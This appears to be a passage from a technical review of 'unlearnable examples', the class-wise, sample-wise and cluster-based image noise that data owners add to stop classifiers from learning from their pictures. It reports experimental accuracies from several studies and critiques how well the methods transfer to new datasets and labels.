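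Ren and colleagues have some evidence for this from noise that isn't class-wise. Besides shuffling noise within each class, they gave images noise made for another class. They seem to have moved each class's noise as a block, since it would otherwise have lost most of its link to the new labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with synthetic noise was 13.15%, about the same as before the move. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 30.15% in one table and 33.91% in another, close to the 30.74% after shuffling within a class. On CIFAR-100, however, error-minimizing noise worked less well when moved between classes (35.50% accuracy) than when shuffled within them (21.63%), so the class it was made for can matter.

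Huang and colleagues tested sample-wise noise by moving the ship images from CIFAR-10, each with the noise made for it, into CIFAR-100. This test can show whether a protected picture stays protected when a trainer combines it with a different dataset, but not whether the noise would protect a new picture, because every ship kept its own noise.

Ren and colleagues tested reuse by adding noise made for CIFAR-10 images to SVHN, which they had cut to at most 5,000 images per class. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 27.59%, compared with 11.64% for noise made for SVHN itself. The transferred noise was weaker but still a strong poison, even though CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles look nothing like SVHN's house numbers. With synthetic noise, the accuracies were 9.58% and 8.46%, both at the level of guessing. Sample-wise noise can therefore be reused too, provided that the patterns within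 a class have enough in common.

A new dataset may have more classes than the old one. Ren and colleagues fill the gap by mixing patterns from two existing classes,

δ_new = α δ_ship + (1 − α) δ_bird,

with α between 0 and 1. They mix two patterns from the same class when they need more patterns for that class. The mixtures remain linearly separable as long as they are distinct, by the nearest-pattern argument, but they are easier to confuse. If α is one half, the new pattern lies halfway between its parents. The lead that the noise gives the right class over either parent grows with the squared distance, so it is only a quarter of the lead between the parents.

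### The face-recognition trials

Of the trials, the face-recognition test by Huang and colleagues most closely resembles a person protecting their own pictures. The network recognized the 50 protected people only 16% of the time. Those people came from the WebFace collection, but Huang and colleagues crafted the noise from photographs of 100 people in another collection, CelebA.

It isn't certain which form of noise the trial used. The commands published with Huang and colleagues' code cover both forms, but only for CIFAR-10. On their project page, they expect someone to make the noise in advance from a public dataset, with one pattern per category, and users to pick the pattern for their picture's category. They add that noise can also be made for each image individually. Noise made from other people's photographs fits the class-wise form better, since sample-wise noise starts from the image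 it will protect. This is only an inference, so the trial is weak evidence that class-wise noise can be reused.

Yu and colleagues repeated the trial with synthetic noise, which is sample-wise and needs no photographs from anyone else. Recognition accuracy was 13.6% for the 50 protected people and over 80% for the others. The difference from the first trial's 16% could easily be chance. About a fifth of WebFace's roughly 494,000 photographs were for testing, so 50 typical people would have only about 470 test photographs between them. The people were also chosen at random, and some faces are easier to recognize than others.

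Fowl and colleagues also used sample-wise noise in their version of the trial, so protecting individual people doesn't require a single pattern per person.

Faces also suit class-wise noise because a face-recognition system treats each person as a class, so the poisoner knows the classes in advance. Each person can choose a noise pattern without consulting anyone, because nobody else, except perhaps friends, will post pictures under their name.

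### Whose classes?

For most other pictures, class-wise noise requires the poisoner to know which classes the trainer will use, and everyone who posts a picture of a given class to add the same pattern.

The second assumption is hard to meet without a central service. If two groups used different ship patterns, a network could still learn to associate both with ships, though Huang and colleagues found that two patterns per class made a weaker poison than one. If every person put their own pattern on all their pictures, the pattern would indicate who posted a picture but little about what it showed.

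The harm from a wrong guess about the classes depends on how the trainer's classes relate to the poisoner's. Suppose the poisoner made one pattern for cats and another for dogs.

- A trainer who merges the two into "animal" gets a class with two patterns. Each pattern still predicts the label, so the shortcut survives.
- A trainer who splits cats into breeds finds the same pattern on every breed. The pattern reveals that the picture shows a cat, but the network has to learn the breeds from the photographs.
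- A trainer who sorts pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes finds both patterns in both classes, so the noise is of almost no use as a shortcut.

Sample-wise noise has this problem too, because the usual methods use the label to optimize each pattern, and synthetic noise uses it to choose a class centre.

A trainer can also begin without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognize two altered copies of a picture as the same picture and to tell them apart from copies of other pictures. The trainer then fits a linear classifier to the network's features. A pattern shared by thousands of ship pictures doesn't help the network in the first stage, because it can't distinguish one of those pictures from another.

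Ren and colleagues tested error-minimizing noise and synthetic noise on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a contrastive learning method. Both barely reduced accuracy, which was 90.04% with clean images, 89.79% with error-minimizing noise and 88.93% with synthetic noise. Noise that other researchers had designed against contrastive learning reduced accuracy to 47.78% under SimCLR but was ineffective under ordinary training with labels, where accuracy was 92.86%.

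Ren and colleagues designed noise that works against both training with labels and contrastive training. The noise must make the contrastive task easy, which requires patterns that differ from image to image, but it must also keep the patterns within a class close together. Accuracy was 10.67% after training with labels and 52.38% after training with SimCLR. The poisoner still needs to know the classes for the part of the method that works against training with labels.

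### One pattern per cluster

*Unlearnable Clusters* (Zhang et al., 2023) adapts class-wise noise for a poisoner who doesn't know the trainer's labels. It groups images that have similar features in a pretrained network and adds the same noise pattern to every image in a group.

1. Pass all the images through a pretrained network and record the features it computes for each one. The network is either a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet or the image half of CLIP.
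2. Sort the images into ten clusters with K-means, a standard method that puts each image with the nearest of ten centres and then adjusts the centres.
3. For each cluster, train a small generator network to produce a single pattern. The pattern should move the features of every image in the cluster towards the centre of the next cluster.
4. Add that pattern to all the images in the cluster.

If f gives the features of an image and μ_(i+1) is the centre of the next cluster, the pattern δ_i for cluster i minimizes

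Σ d(f(x + δ_i), μ_(i+1)), summed over the images x in cluster i,

where d is a measure of distance. The last cluster moves towards the first. The noise budget is 16/255, twice the usual one for small images.

The paper compares this with older poisons on six datasets of larger pictures. The older methods need labels, so they received the guesses of a network trained on ImageNet, which often disagreed with the labels the trainer used. These are the clean test accuracies of ResNet-18:

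| Dataset | No noise | Error-minimizing | Clusters, ResNet-50 features | Clusters, CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 62.31% | 52.96% | 12.21% | 4.69% |
| Cars | 67.18% | 54.43% | 33.57% | 4.74% |
| Flowers | 67.18% | 50.58% | 35.55% | 10.07% |
| Food | 78.97% | 75.47% | 55.29% | 19.07% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.08% | 38.48% | 20.38% | 3.89% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.76% | 74.20% | 54.80% | 39.78% |

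With the wrong labels, error-minimizing, error-maximizing and synthetic noise all did similarly little damage. The cluster patterns did much more, especially with CLIP features, although the network still reached 39.78% accuracy on ImageNet.

The comparison puts the older methods at a greater disadvantage than many real situations would. The owner of a site about pets, for example, probably knows the breeds or could guess that a trainer would use them. The comparison also omits an obvious control, giving each cluster a random pattern. Random class-wise patterns often work as well as optimized ones, so the clustering may account for much of the effect and the generators for little.

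*Unlearnable Clusters* also tests what happens when the trainer changes the labels. The simulated trainer merged the 37 breeds in the Pets dataset into 5 to 36 classes by grouping breeds with similar names. Accuracy stayed close to chance for every number of classes. The number of clusters made little difference once there were at least ten.

Two commercial services gave similar results on the Cars dataset, where the poisoner did not know the details of the network or its training. On Microsoft Azure, accuracy was 48.45% with clean images, 44.06% with error-minimizing noise and 22.47% with the best cluster patterns. On Baidu's PaddlePaddle, the figures were 83.74%, 44.40% and 11.49%, so error-minimizing noise with the wrong labels still lowered accuracy by about 39 percentage points. Both services used their fastest training setting, and longer training might give different results.

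In this scheme, an owner could easily protect a new image by finding the nearest cluster centre and adding its stored pattern, without knowing what the image shows. The main experiments don't test this, because every protected image was also used to craft the patterns.

With only ten noise patterns for 37 breeds, a network that used only the pattern could classify at most 10/37, or 27%, of the training images correctly if the breeds are equally common. Yet ResNet-18 reached 100% accuracy on the poisoned training images and over 60% on new test images that carried the noise, about as good as a network trained and tested on clean images. It must have learned a good deal about the breeds, but in a way that fails without the noise.

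The content of the pictures can therefore still be learned, and the protection depends on the trainer not having the patterns. All the images in a cluster carry the same pattern, so a trainer could recover every pattern from ten leaked originals, one from each cluster.
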